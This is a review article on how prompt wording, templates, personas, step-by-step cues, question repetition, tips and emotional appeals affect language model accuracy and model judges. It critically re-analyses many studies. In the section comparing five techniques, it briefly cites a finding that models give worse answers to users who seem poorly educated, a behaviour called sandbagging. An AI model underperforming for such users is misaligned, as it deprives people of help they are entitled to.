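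Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. They concluded that templates have minimal impact on correctness, but their figures support this only for total scores. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions received the same mark under every template. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, only 52% did. On the other 24 questions, the model was right under at least one template and wrong under at least one other. The model gave its most likely output each time, so sampling noise doesn't explain these differences.

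The 52% figure is also easy to over-interpret, because one odd result among twelve is enough to count a question as changed. Hua and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.67 for GPQA Diamond, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Two sets of right-or-wrong marks would disagree by chance on at most half the questions, so a kappa of 0.67 implies that two templates picked at random disagree on at most about 16% of them. That is still a lot of questions for a rewording to affect, and harder questions probably produce more of the near ties that make a model sensitive to wording.

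The typical results of the 2023 and 2025 studies differ less than their headline figures do. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, a spread of 7.5 points over ten layouts corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. The seven models Hua and colleagues tested had standard deviations between 0.5 and 2 points on ARC-Challenge when a model judged the answers. The models and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the very large spreads look most like marking errors.

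Whether an answer in the wrong format counts as wrong depends on who receives it. A person can understand "Carbon dioxide" as an answer, but the change in format is a fault worth fixing for a company whose software expects a single letter.

### Questions with known answers

In studies from 2026, wording affects ratings and open-ended writing most. On questions with known answers, average accuracy usually stays about the same, but individual answers still change.

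*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four pathology systems that answer questions about images of tissue. Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on any system's accuracy, but it changed the answers to between 8% and 23% of the items. When the framing of the prompt changed as well, the figure was 25%. A benchmark score doesn't measure this inconsistency, which would matter to a patient whose diagnosis depended on how a question was phrased.

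Studies of rewording need rewordings that keep the original meaning, and medical text is easy to alter by accident. Software that compares sentences by their overall content rates "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as very similar. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) therefore used a stricter filter. They generated ten rewordings of each of 200 medical questions and kept a rewording only if a model trained to recognise logical implication found that it and the original implied each other. A model judge then checked the remaining rewordings, and a clinical expert audited them.

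They tested 16 open models on these questions, including medical models and general ones of similar size from the same families. Medical training did not reliably make answers more stable. Some medical models were among the most stable, but strong general models were competitive with them. How much a model's confidence shifted between wordings was only weakly related to whether its answer changed, so steady confidence is not a reliable sign that the wording didn't matter.

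*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reports that models mostly handle synonyms well but handle restructured sentences less well. This evidence is weaker, partly because the models tested are old, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. The paper's examples of synonyms also include replacing "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope". If such substitutions were common in the test, some answers changed because the meaning of the question had changed.

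A similar problem affects the gene-ranking experiment in *When Stability Fails*. One wording stressed statistical significance and the other stressed effect size, so even a careful human analyst might have returned two different lists. The reported overlap scores correspond to 17 shared genes out of 20 for GPT-5.2 and 3 out of 20 for Gemini 3, while Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same list under both wordings. Claude's consistency does not show that it was accurate, because in a separate check it returned 20 gene names per run that did not appear in the table.

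Wording can also make little difference on average when there is no official right answer. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models whether to deal first with a person or animal in little danger or with a nearby object that was being damaged, such as a dog and a watercolour painting in the rain. A model rewrote the questions, and two others rejected any version that changed the meaning, which left 262 pairs of original and reworded questions. Under the original wording, three recent chat models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 Flash and Kimi K3, chose the person or animal between 15% and 17% of the time. Rewording moved these rates by 1 to 3 percentage points, all within the margin of error, but the margins were wide enough to allow for real shifts of several points.

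### Open-ended writing

A reply to an open-ended request can vary in many more ways than the answer to a multiple-choice question. In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) asked ten models to describe a creature from another planet. Three model judges then scored each description from 0 to 10 by counting how many of ten biological features, such as body symmetry and means of movement, differed in kind from those of animals on Earth.

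Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen tried the basic request in six wordings, with 30 replies per model for the original and 10 for each of the others. A model's average score typically differed by 1.21 points between two wordings, and the median rank correlation was 0.75. They had decided in advance to call two wordings equivalent if the rank correlation was at least 0.9 and the average difference was at most 1 point. Only one of the 15 pairs met both criteria.

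The scores for each wording suggest that much of this difference comes from the meaning of particular words:

| Key words in the request | Average score of the ten models |
|---|---|
| "Imagine a creature", "alien planet" (original) | 4.1 |
| "Describe, in detail, a creature", "another planet" | 4.3 |
| "Envision a creature", "alien world" | 4.3 |
| "Think of a creature", "alien planet" | 4.5 |
| "Imagine a living being that evolved", "a planet other than Earth" | 5.5 |
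| "Picture an organism", "a planet other than Earth" | 6.5 |

The four requests that use the word "creature" score within half a point of one another, whether the verb is "imagine", "envision", "think" or "describe". The two highest-scoring requests use broader nouns, such as "organism", which could mean a fungus or a floating mat of cells, whereas a creature is usually an animal. Both requests also mention Earth, which might encourage a contrast with it, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. All ten models scored higher with "organism" than with the original wording, so the increase is unlikely to be noise.

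The opening verb of the creative prompts made little difference here, although people who write shared templates often fuss over it. Replacing a noun with one that most people would accept as a synonym may have changed which answers the models treated as suitable.

### Model judges

Many studies of prompts now depend on model judges, which need prompts themselves. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured how much the wording of those prompts affects the judges' grades. They gave 25 judges 880 items to grade under pairs of similar instructions. In one pair, the first instruction asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the second asked whether it was "accurate".

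To separate the effect of wording from sampling noise, Bellibatlu and colleagues also repeated each prompt unchanged. Their measure of sensitivity is

agreement between two wordings − agreement between two identical runs

Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. It gave the same rating 91.6% of the time when the prompt was repeated and 73.6% when it was reworded, a drop of 18 percentage points. Very inconsistent judges can show a misleadingly small drop because their agreement is low to begin with, so the main averages exclude results where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

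| Judging task | Average agreement lost through rewording |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Deciding whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Choosing the better of two replies | 4.5 points |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

A five-point scale leaves more room for disagreement than a yes-or-no question, but coherence still showed the largest loss when Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the scale to two categories. Judge models from the same company also tend to share weaknesses. After the researchers accounted for this, only the effects for coherence and truth were clearly larger than the 2-point threshold they had set.

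These results don't overturn the finding of Hua and colleagues. Their judge compared each reply with a known answer, which is much closer to checking a fact than to rating coherence. They also gave the judge the same instructions for all twelve templates, so a poor wording of those instructions would probably have shifted all the scores in a similar way, though it could still have changed which model came first.

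In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) wrote five versions of each judge's prompt and used them to compare four models. When the judge scored answers to factual questions against the correct answer, 43% of the models' positions in the ranking changed between versions. GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, and Qwen3.6-Plus anywhere from first to fourth. In one test of conversation quality, the ranking never changed. Each ranking was based on only 100 examples, so models of similar ability could easily swap places.

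Subasic and colleagues also gave the reworded instructions to human annotators, whose agreement had a kappa of 0.80. The model judges reached 0.89 when the prompt stayed the same but far less when it changed (0.24 in the paper's text, an average of 0.40 in its results table). Some of the drop may be due to real differences in meaning. One version uses the criterion "understandable" and another uses "clear and easy to comprehend", which is a higher standard. When annotators rated how far the prompts described the same task, the average score was 76 out of 100.

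Smaller experiments produced mixed results. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two judge models on ten questions, and a new prompt reversed the preferred answer in 5 of the 20 cases. The new prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so the phrasing was not the only change. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), one judge kept the same verdict on 92% of 299 conversations when it had to give its reasons first. Different judge models given the same prompt agreed with one another on 77% to 90% of the conversations.

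One remedy is to ask for the same judgement in several wordings. Subasic and colleagues got closer to human ratings by accepting a verdict only when more than half of the wordings produced it. In one dataset, the correlation with human ratings rose from at most 0.44 for a single wording to 0.63. They did not test whether repeating one prompt five times would have helped as much. Excluding cases where the wordings disagree also removes some of the hardest ones.

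People outside research face the same problem when they compare two shared prompts by asking a chatbot to rate the answers out of ten. They have probably never tested the wording of their rating request, and if the two ratings are close, a different wording might reverse their order.

### Larger and newer models

Evidence that models become less sensitive to wording as they improve is patchy. The largest model that Sclar and colleagues tested, LLaMA-2-70B, had a median spread of 17 points over 320 layouts, compared with 6.4 for GPT-3.5. The two figures come from different scoring methods, so they can't be compared directly, but they do show that size alone did not eliminate the sensitivity.

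Bellibatlu and colleagues found that size did not predict stability within a family of judges either. On coherence ratings, rewording reduced agreement by 33 points for Meta's small Llama 3 8B and by 22 for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, which fits the view that larger models are more stable. However, the loss was nearly the same for Claude Opus 4.7 (18 points) and its smaller relative Claude Haiku (21 points). Gemini 3.7 Flash lost only 6 points.

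Recent models remain sensitive to wording when the task is open-ended. In the alien-creature test, GPT-6 Astra's average score ranged from 2.1 to 5.1 across the six wordings, and Claude Opus 5.5's ranged from 3.8 to 6.6. Asking for a living being that "evolved" gave GPT-6 Astra its highest score, but Claude Opus 5.5 scored about the same as it did with the original request.

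## Step-by-step instructions, expert roles and repeated questions

Some prompt patterns are popular with users and have also been studied in research papers. The best known tell the model to reason step by step, give it the role of an expert, or repeat the question. Each has fairly fixed wording and a claimed average effect, so researchers can test it on questions with known answers. Most of the famous results come from models no longer in use. Newer models respond differently, partly because developers have trained them to do what the prompts used to ask for.

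### "Let's think step by step"

A step-by-step prompt, also called a chain-of-thought prompt, asks a model to write out its reasoning before the answer. At first, these prompts included several problems with worked solutions. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) replaced the examples with one sentence, "Let's think step by step". Reynolds and McDonell had used a similar sentence on a simple arithmetic problem in 2021, but they didn't measure its effect across tasks.

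Kojima and colleagues put the sentence at the start of the model's answer, so the model continued from it. Once the model had written its reasoning, they added "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" and let it finish. This method raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a successor to GPT-3, from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set.

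The usual explanation starts from the fact that a model puts every token through the same number of layers. If the answer comes first, all the work has to fit into very few passes. If the model writes out steps, each step joins the context and later passes can build on it. Kojima and colleagues compared 16 phrases on MultiArith, and the results fit this explanation:

| Phrase at the start of the answer | Accuracy |
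|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| "First," | 77.3% |
| "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." | 72.2% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8% |
| No phrase | 17.7% |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5% |

The word "First," improves accuracy almost as much as "Let's think step by step", presumably because text that begins that way tends to continue in steps. Phrases that don't lead the model to reason barely change accuracy.

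Some of the paper's other gains depended on how the researchers extracted the answer. One task asks whether a coin is still heads up after four people have each flipped it or left it alone. Accuracy rose from 12.8% to 91.4%, but guessing would score about 50%, so many of the original replies must have been in a form that the marking program couldn't use. When Kojima and colleagues extracted answers with the plainer cue "The answer is", accuracy was 53.8% without the phrase and 87.8% with it. The gain was still large, but it was 34 points instead of 79. The MultiArith result barely changed with the plainer cue.

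Even in 2022, telling a model to think step by step did not help with commonsense questions. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found that step-by-step prompts help mainly with mathematics and formal logic. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of subjects, models did almost as well answering directly, unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign.

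Gains on suitable tasks have also shrunk in some newer models. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) reports small or negative effects for GPT-4o and, to a lesser extent, Mistral-Large. It also reports that some newer models still benefit from the older techniques, so a model's release date does not reliably predict whether the phrase will help.

### Expert roles

A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a particular character or expert. Most are short, such as "You are a lawyer", but Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) used much longer ones in *ExpertPrompting*, the study that did most to promote the method. They had GPT-3.5 write a separate expert description for each of 52,000 instructions and then answer as that expert. They reasoned that a model can act as a given person if the description is detailed enough. GPT-4 judged 500 pairs of answers, preferring the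 expert's answer in 48.5% and the ordinary answer in 23%.

The published example shows why this is weak evidence for the role itself. For a request to describe the structure of an atom, the description introduces a physicist and then outlines the answer, mentioning protons, neutrons, a central nucleus and electrons in shells. Answers produced with expert descriptions also averaged 138 words, compared with 108 for ordinary answers, and the judge may have rewarded the extra detail. When Xu and colleagues tried a generic instruction to answer as an expert in the field, the average was 109 words.

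A judge's preference is also different from accuracy. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 roles on 2,410 MMLU questions with open models from four families. They assigned each role both to the model ("You are a lawyer") and to the person it was talking to ("You are talking to a lawyer"). No role did significantly better than a prompt without one, and a few did worse. Roles that matched the question's subject did slightly better than those that didn't.

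Zheng and colleagues also found that accuracy would rise considerably if one could pick the best role for each question, but random effects would produce the same result. If roles randomly change the model's choice between answers that are almost equally likely, at least one of the 162 roles will usually happen to give the right answer. The gain is only useful in practice if someone can choose the role in advance, and the automatic methods that Zheng and colleagues tried often did no better than a random choice.

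Roles have some effect beyond that of a change in wording. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" and found that results varied more between personas than between paraphrases in all seven models. *Principled Personas* (2025) reports more favourable results for expert roles than Zheng and colleagues do. Expert personas often helped or made no difference, and only occasionally did harm. However, irrelevant details such as a name or a favourite colour frequently lowered performance, which is a reason to avoid the elaborate characters found in some shared templates.

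Separating accuracy from judged quality helps explain the disagreement. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, measured both. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. On MT-Bench, where a model judge scores open-ended answers out of ten, the long personas raised scores in five of eight categories, including writing and extracting information from a text, but lowered them in coding, mathematics and the humanities. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona strengthens behaviour learned in instruction tuning, such as tone and layout, but interferes with recalling facts learned earlier in training.

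The evidence for that explanation is thin. MT-Bench has only ten questions per category, and in one published example a mathematics persona lowered the score for a single dice problem from 9 to 1.5. One such answer can outweigh the reported losses in mathematics (0.10) and the humanities (0.20). The MMLU result is more solid, though Hu and colleagues found that the size of the effect varied between models. They also tested two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem before answering. Every persona, whatever its field, raised these models' scores for reasoning, coding and science. The models seem to have responded to the longer prompt, since matching the persona's field to the task added almost nothing.

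The choice of adjective can also affect judged quality. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which tested roles such as essayist and translator, outputs written under the instruction "You are a world-class [role]" were judged better than those written under "You are a skilled [role]" in 61.2% of comparisons. The figure was 74.4% for essays and 54.4% for translations, the latter too close to 50% to rule out chance.

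### Repeating the question

Later tokens can't affect how a model processes earlier ones, so the model processes a long story without using a question that comes after it. Repeating the whole prompt gets around this, because every token in the second copy can draw on all of the first, including the question.

*Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2023, a different team from the one behind ExpertPrompting) tested repeating the question with a template that gives the question, then "Read the question again:", then the question a second time. A step-by-step prompt can follow. When OpenAI's text-davinci-003 answered directly, the template raised average accuracy by 3.8 points on arithmetic, 2.5 on commonsense questions and 1.9 on symbolic puzzles. It still helped on most tasks when the model also reasoned step by step.

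The results for GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, were less consistent. Repetition improved 20 of the 28 results, but on a set of algebra problems it lowered accuracy from 63.8% to 59.4%. Xu and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 often wrote out its reasoning on such problems without being told to, and suspected that extra instructions disrupted this. Accuracy was highest when the prompt included the question two or three times, and fell with further repeats.

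Two years later, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) of Google Research provided stronger evidence in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. They pasted the prompt twice, with no linking sentence. They tested seven commercial models on ten benchmark versions, making 70 tests, and asked the models not to reason. Repetition significantly improved results in 47 tests and significantly worsened them in none. Their threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only three or four wins and about as many losses.

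Fourteen of the 70 tests used two tasks the team designed to show the method at its best. In one, the model has to give the 25th name in a list of 50, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%. Even if all fourteen were wins, that leaves at least 33 wins in the other 56 tests. Two results support the proposed mechanism. The gains were larger when the answer options came before the question, and padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help.

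Repeating the question loses most of its benefit when the model reasons first. With a step-by-step prompt, Leviathan and colleagues counted 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties for repetition. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) found the same pattern in the open model Qwen2.5-32B, where repeating the question added an average of 3.09 points when the model was instructed to answer directly and 0.67 points with default prompts.

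This may be because reasoning models often begin by restating the question themselves, so repeating it in the prompt adds little. *Echoes as Anchors* (2026) tested whether that restatement matters by inserting it into failed attempts at GSM8K problems. Accuracy rose by 8 to 10 points in two reasoning models but did not rise in a model without reasoning training.

### Five techniques tested together

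Most of these studies used different models, questions and scoring methods, so their results are hard to compare. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) tested five techniques under the same conditions. It ran GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two sizes of Llama 3 at temperature 0 between 6 and 17 June 2024.

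The researchers took 150 questions from each of five benchmarks, covering common sense, arithmetic, science, multi-step inference and trick questions that are easy to get wrong in haste. They chose all 750 by hand because many published questions were faulty. In CommonsenseQA, for instance, 10.9% of questions had punctuation errors that a simple program could find. In every prompt, they told the model to write its final answer after "####". Software compared that answer with the correct one, GPT-4o marked the cases the software couldn't settle, and the researchers double-checked the marks.

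The five techniques were a step-by-step prompt, an expert description, a repeated question, an emotional phrase such as "This is very important to my career", and a short biography of the user placed before the question. An earlier study reported that models give worse answers to people who seem poorly educated, a behaviour it called sandbagging.

| Addition to the prompt | Average change in accuracy |
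|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 0% |
| Expert description | +1% |
| Emotional phrase | +1% |
| Biography of a highly educated user | −1% |
| Biography of a poorly educated user | −1% |

None of these averages differed significantly from zero, but repeating the question significantly improved both Llama 3 models, by very roughly 7 to 11 points judging from the reported test statistics. No other model gained more than 2. Vaugrante and colleagues concluded that most of the techniques do not reliably improve reasoning, and compared this to psychology, where many well-known findings have failed to replicate.

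### The 115% claim for emotional phrases

Vaugrante and colleagues also found a problem in the original research on emotional phrases before they ran their own test. In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) added 11 phrases, based on theories of human motivation, to prompts for 45 tasks. They reported relative improvements of 8% on 24 fairly easy tasks and 115% on 21 harder ones from the BIG-Bench collection. A relative improvement is the change divided by the starting score, so it can be very large when the starting score is close to zero.

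Both headline figures use the best of the 11 phrases for each task, chosen after the results were known. Even if all 11 phrases had the same effect, the best of 11 noisy results would typically be about 1.6 standard deviations above their average. The 115% also depends on a very low starting score. On the BIG-Bench scale, 0 means random guessing and 100 means human expert performance. With prompts written by people, the best phrases raised the average score from 10.16 to 11.92, or 17%. With prompts written by a program, they raised it from 2.39 to 7.47, or 213%. The 115% is the average of these two percentages, although the larger gain was only about 5 points.

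When Vaugrante and colleagues averaged the results for all 11 phrases, the relative gain was 4.42% on BIG-Bench and 2.58% across all the benchmarks. The second figure is calculated from the published table, where the average scores for human-written prompts add up to 109.78 without the phrases and 112.61 with them. Including the machine-written prompts would raise it to about 3.6%, which doesn't change the conclusion. On the easy tasks, when the prompt contained no examples, GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, scored slightly lower with the average phrase (78.96%) than without one (80.75%).

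The recalculation doesn't cover a separate part of the study, which had 106 participants. In that part, Li and colleagues reported that emotional phrases improved ratings of GPT-4's open-ended answers by 10.9%.

### What the replication could have missed

A result of "no significant difference" is only as informative as the test is sensitive. If n questions are answered under each prompt and accuracy is about p, the smallest difference that a standard unpaired test has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

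2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

For one model on one benchmark, n is 150. With accuracy near 80%, the smallest reliably detectable difference is about 13 percentage points, so a real gain of 5 or even 10 points would often have gone undetected. Combining a model's results on all five benchmarks lowers this threshold to about 6 points, and combining all six models lowers it to between 2 and 3. The overall averages are therefore good evidence against large general effects, but the results for particular models and tasks provide much weaker evidence.

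Vaugrante and colleagues could have made the test more sensitive without adding questions. Each model answered the same questions under both prompts, so they could have used a paired test, which counts only the questions on which the two results differed. If the results differed on 10% of the questions, a paired test on 150 questions would reliably detect a difference of about 7 points instead of 13.

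The largest individual effects need the same caution. With the step-by-step prompt, Llama 3 70B lost 11.3 points on one benchmark and gained 8.7 on another. Only the loss was statistically significant. Each technique had 30 combinations of model and benchmark, so one or two significant results would be expected by chance.

A more basic problem with the step-by-step comparison is that the ordinary prompt didn't limit how much models wrote before "####", and several already reasoned at length. GPT-4o averaged 531 characters under the ordinary prompt and 931 under the step-by-step one, so for that model the experiment mostly compared some reasoning with more reasoning. Vaugrante and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 often gave short answers to the ordinary prompt and still didn't improve significantly with the step-by-step one, which is a fair reply but rests on one model.

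In 2022, Kojima and colleagues had already reported no real gain on two of the five benchmarks, CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA. The largest average gain in the replication, 2.8 points, was on the arithmetic benchmark, as earlier work would predict, but it was not statistically significant. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that adding the phrase still helps such models much, but it doesn't show that written reasoning was useless in the first place.

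The test of expert roles also differed from the original. Xu and colleagues used long descriptions tailored to each question and asked a judge which answer was better. The replication measured accuracy, and its published example of a role describes someone who explains complicated ideas simply, without naming a field. Both results can therefore be correct. The replication paper also criticises the Re-Reading study for using only 112 tasks, but 112 was the number of experiments, which covered 14 whole datasets.

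### Models that reason without being told to

Reasoning models are a harder test for all of these prompts. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and compared three prompts. The minimal prompt presented the question and asked for the answer. The expert prompt began "You are a world-class LSAT instructor who has scored a perfect 180", set out a five-step method and added "Think step by step". The third told the model to reply with only the letter of the answer. Under all three prompts, the models could reason privately before replying.

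The main comparison used 1,037 questions from ten past exams:

| Model | Minimal prompt | Expert role and method | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% |
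| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% |

Ku found no significant overall difference between the prompts for any model, then ran equivalence tests to check whether the differences were small enough to ignore. These tests start from the assumption that two prompts differ by at least a set margin, here 2 percentage points in either direction, and the prompts count as equivalent only if the data rule that out. All three pairs of prompts passed for the first five models in the table, and two pairs passed for QwQ-32B. No pair passed for the two small models, because their answers varied too much.

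The strongest models already scored too high with the minimal prompt for any other prompt to improve them much. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, so another prompt could have added at most 1.2 points. The tests do show that the other prompts didn't lower these models' scores much. The two small models had plenty of room to improve, but the expert prompt raised one's score by 1.2 points and lowered the other's by 1.5, and neither change was significant.

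The expert prompt may have hurt some models' performance on the logical reasoning questions. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 97.5%, and Kimi K2 Thinking's from 97.8% to 95.9%. But Ku tested two kinds of question in eight models, so a few low p-values are weak evidence. The expert prompt also combined a role, a method and a step-by-step instruction, so the study can't show whether one of them helped while another hurt.

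A smaller test in the same study shows how easily a prompt can seem to work. On a single exam of 77 questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.2% with the minimal prompt and 70.1% when told to give only the letter. The difference was statistically significant, and a user who ran only this test could easily have concluded that asking for short answers improves accuracy. On the 1,037 questions, however, the same instruction lowered accuracy by half a percentage point.

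Turning off the private reasoning had a clearer effect than any of the prompts. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 95.5% and Claude Opus 4's from 97.9% to 95.4%, which means both models made more than twice as many mistakes.

The LSAT results may not apply to every reasoning model or to less familiar tasks. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) found that step-by-step prompts changed how accurate DeepSeek's reasoning models were and how much they reasoned. With a direct prompt, the models sometimes used fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning. Adding worked examples made the amount of reasoning more consistent, and many correct answers came after about 100 tokens.

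Longer reasoning doesn't always make a model more accurate. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tested this by repeatedly adding the word "Wait" to a model's reasoning to keep it going. Accuracy rose at first and then fell. Running several separate attempts was a better use of the extra computation than prolonging one.

### The cost in time and tokens

A step-by-step prompt makes the model write more, so the user waits longer and often pays more. In the 2024 replication, GPT-4o's answers grew by 75% with almost no change in accuracy. Repeating the question adds less delay, because a model can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel but has to write its answer one token at a time. Leviathan and colleagues found that repetition did not lengthen answers and that response times rose only for Claude models with very long prompts. Pasting in a long report twice still doubles the input,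 which may then exceed the model's context window.

With reasoning models, users now control much of the step-by-step reasoning with a setting instead of the prompt. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI's models now accept reasoning effort levels from "none" to "max", and OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens as output. Gemini has a similar control.

Reasoning can add very little to the cost of one answer. *TimeStampEval* (2025) measured how well Gemini 2.5 Flash could find the timestamp of a quotation in a transcript. Reasoning typically took 600 to 850 tokens and cost about a fifth of a cent. It greatly improved results for poorly designed prompts, and raising the limit from 1,000 tokens to 20,000 made no noticeable difference because the model rarely used the extra tokens. A company that makes a million such requests would still pay about $2,000 for the reasoning.

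A phrase in the prompt may still matter when the product automatically sets the amount of reasoning. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) describes two conversations in which ChatGPT was asked to count the references in a document. In one, GPT-5 reasoned for less than five seconds and gave a wrong total. In the other, it took about 400 seconds and got the number right. The guide therefore recommends telling models to "think hard". Two conversations are too few to show that the phrase works, and users who can set the reasoning effort directly can get more reasoning more dependably that way.

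## Tips, emotional appeals and politeness

Some users prompt a model as if it were a person they could motivate. They promise it money, tell it how they feel, or ask politely or rudely. Such wording is a kind of framing, which signals urgency, authority, feeling or a relationship without changing the requested task. Framing could work even if models have no desires, because offers of payment and polite requests may tend to precede more careful answers in their training text.

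### The promised tip

The tipping claim grew out of a joke about tipping ChatGPT, made on 28 November 2023 by a programmer who posts on X as thebes. Someone asked whether a tip would improve its performance, and she posted the results of a test on 1 December. According to Windows Central's *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses*, she asked for the code for a simple convnet, a kind of neural network often used on images. She added that she wouldn't tip, would tip $20 for a perfect solution, or would tip $200, and averaged the length of five responses.

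Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows That Offering Tips To ChatGPT Improves Responses* reports that, compared with a prompt that didn't mention tips, responses were 2% shorter when the prompt said there would be no tip, 6% longer when it offered $20 and 11% longer when it offered $200. The test measured only length, and five responses are too few to establish even an effect on length. In its headline, Windows Central still promised more accurate responses and credited "a new study".

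The tip soon appeared in *Principled Instructions Are All You Need*, a research paper from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI. The sixth of its 26 principles is to add "I'm going to tip $xxx for a better solution!" Search Engine Journal reports a 45% improvement for this principle, from a comparison that used one response to each of 20 questions. If the 45% is the share of questions with better responses, nine questions improved.

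Salinas and Morstatter (2024) started a larger test on the day thebes posted her results. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* cites her post as the inspiration for their tipping prompts. They tested GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2, at temperature 0, on a total of 11,000 items from 11 tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or whether a sentence is grammatical. Each prompt ended with "I won't tip by the way.", "I'm going to tip $1 for a perfect response!" or the same offer with a larger amount.

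| Ending | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of a tip | 41.8% | 57.7% | 65.0% | 78.6% |
| Won't tip | 35.3% | 55.2% | 63.1% | 78.0% |
| $1 | 52.0% | 57.9% | 62.1% | 78.2% |
| $10 | 52.6% | 56.1% | 61.0% | 78.3% |
| $100 | 50.6% | 54.0% | 59.0% | 78.2% |
| $1,000 | 47.8% | 52.0% | 56.9% | 78.1% |

GPT-3.5, the only one of the four models that people were using in ChatGPT, scored almost the same with every ending. Llama 2 7B gained about 10 points from the smaller tips, but its score without a tip was no better than chance. Eight of the tasks have two possible answers, one has three, one has four and one asks for a number, so random guessing would average about 42%. The extra sentence may simply have made the model repeat the same wrong label less often. Asking for the answer in a different data format also raised this model's score, to 46.1%.

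Salinas and Morstatter suggest that larger models are more robust to such additions. That fits GPT-3.5 but not Llama 2 70B, whose accuracy fell with each increase in the tip and ended 8 points below its starting score.

These models are now obsolete, but a recent study reaches a similar conclusion about current ones. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work for pay, such as adding numbers, counting the zeros in a table and solving a small sudoku. They compared a neutral prompt with four others, which varied in what they said about payment for correct answers and in whether they asked the model to behave like a human participant. Every model did every task 20 times with each prompt. Neither what the prompts said about payment nor the request to act human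 had a detectable effect on accuracy.

The models had room to improve, since they averaged between 25% and 37% on the three hardest tasks with the neutral prompt. Each prompt had 3,680 answers across all models and tasks, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 3 percentage points. With only 20 runs for one model on one task, however, a difference of 40 percentage points could easily go undetected, so a promise of money might still help a particular model on a particular task. Belotti and colleagues also limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, including any reasoning, which left little room for a promise of money to improve answers by making a model reason for longer.

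Tips and emotional appeals can raise a model's rating of its own motivation without improving its performance. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), offering money to Mistral 7B, a small open model, raised its rating of its own motivation before the task from 81.0 to 85.0, while its performance score fell from 5.11 to 5.01. A prompt meant to induce guilt raised the rating to 89.8 and left performance at 5.11. A model's own report of its motivation is therefore a poor guide to whether an appeal works.

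### Emotional wording

Emotional appeals had more research behind them at first, mainly because of the claimed 115% improvement. That figure shrank to about 4% when Vaugrante and colleagues averaged all the phrases, most of which encouraged the model or stressed the task's importance. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested outbursts about the user's own feelings, which are probably closer to what people type when they are upset.

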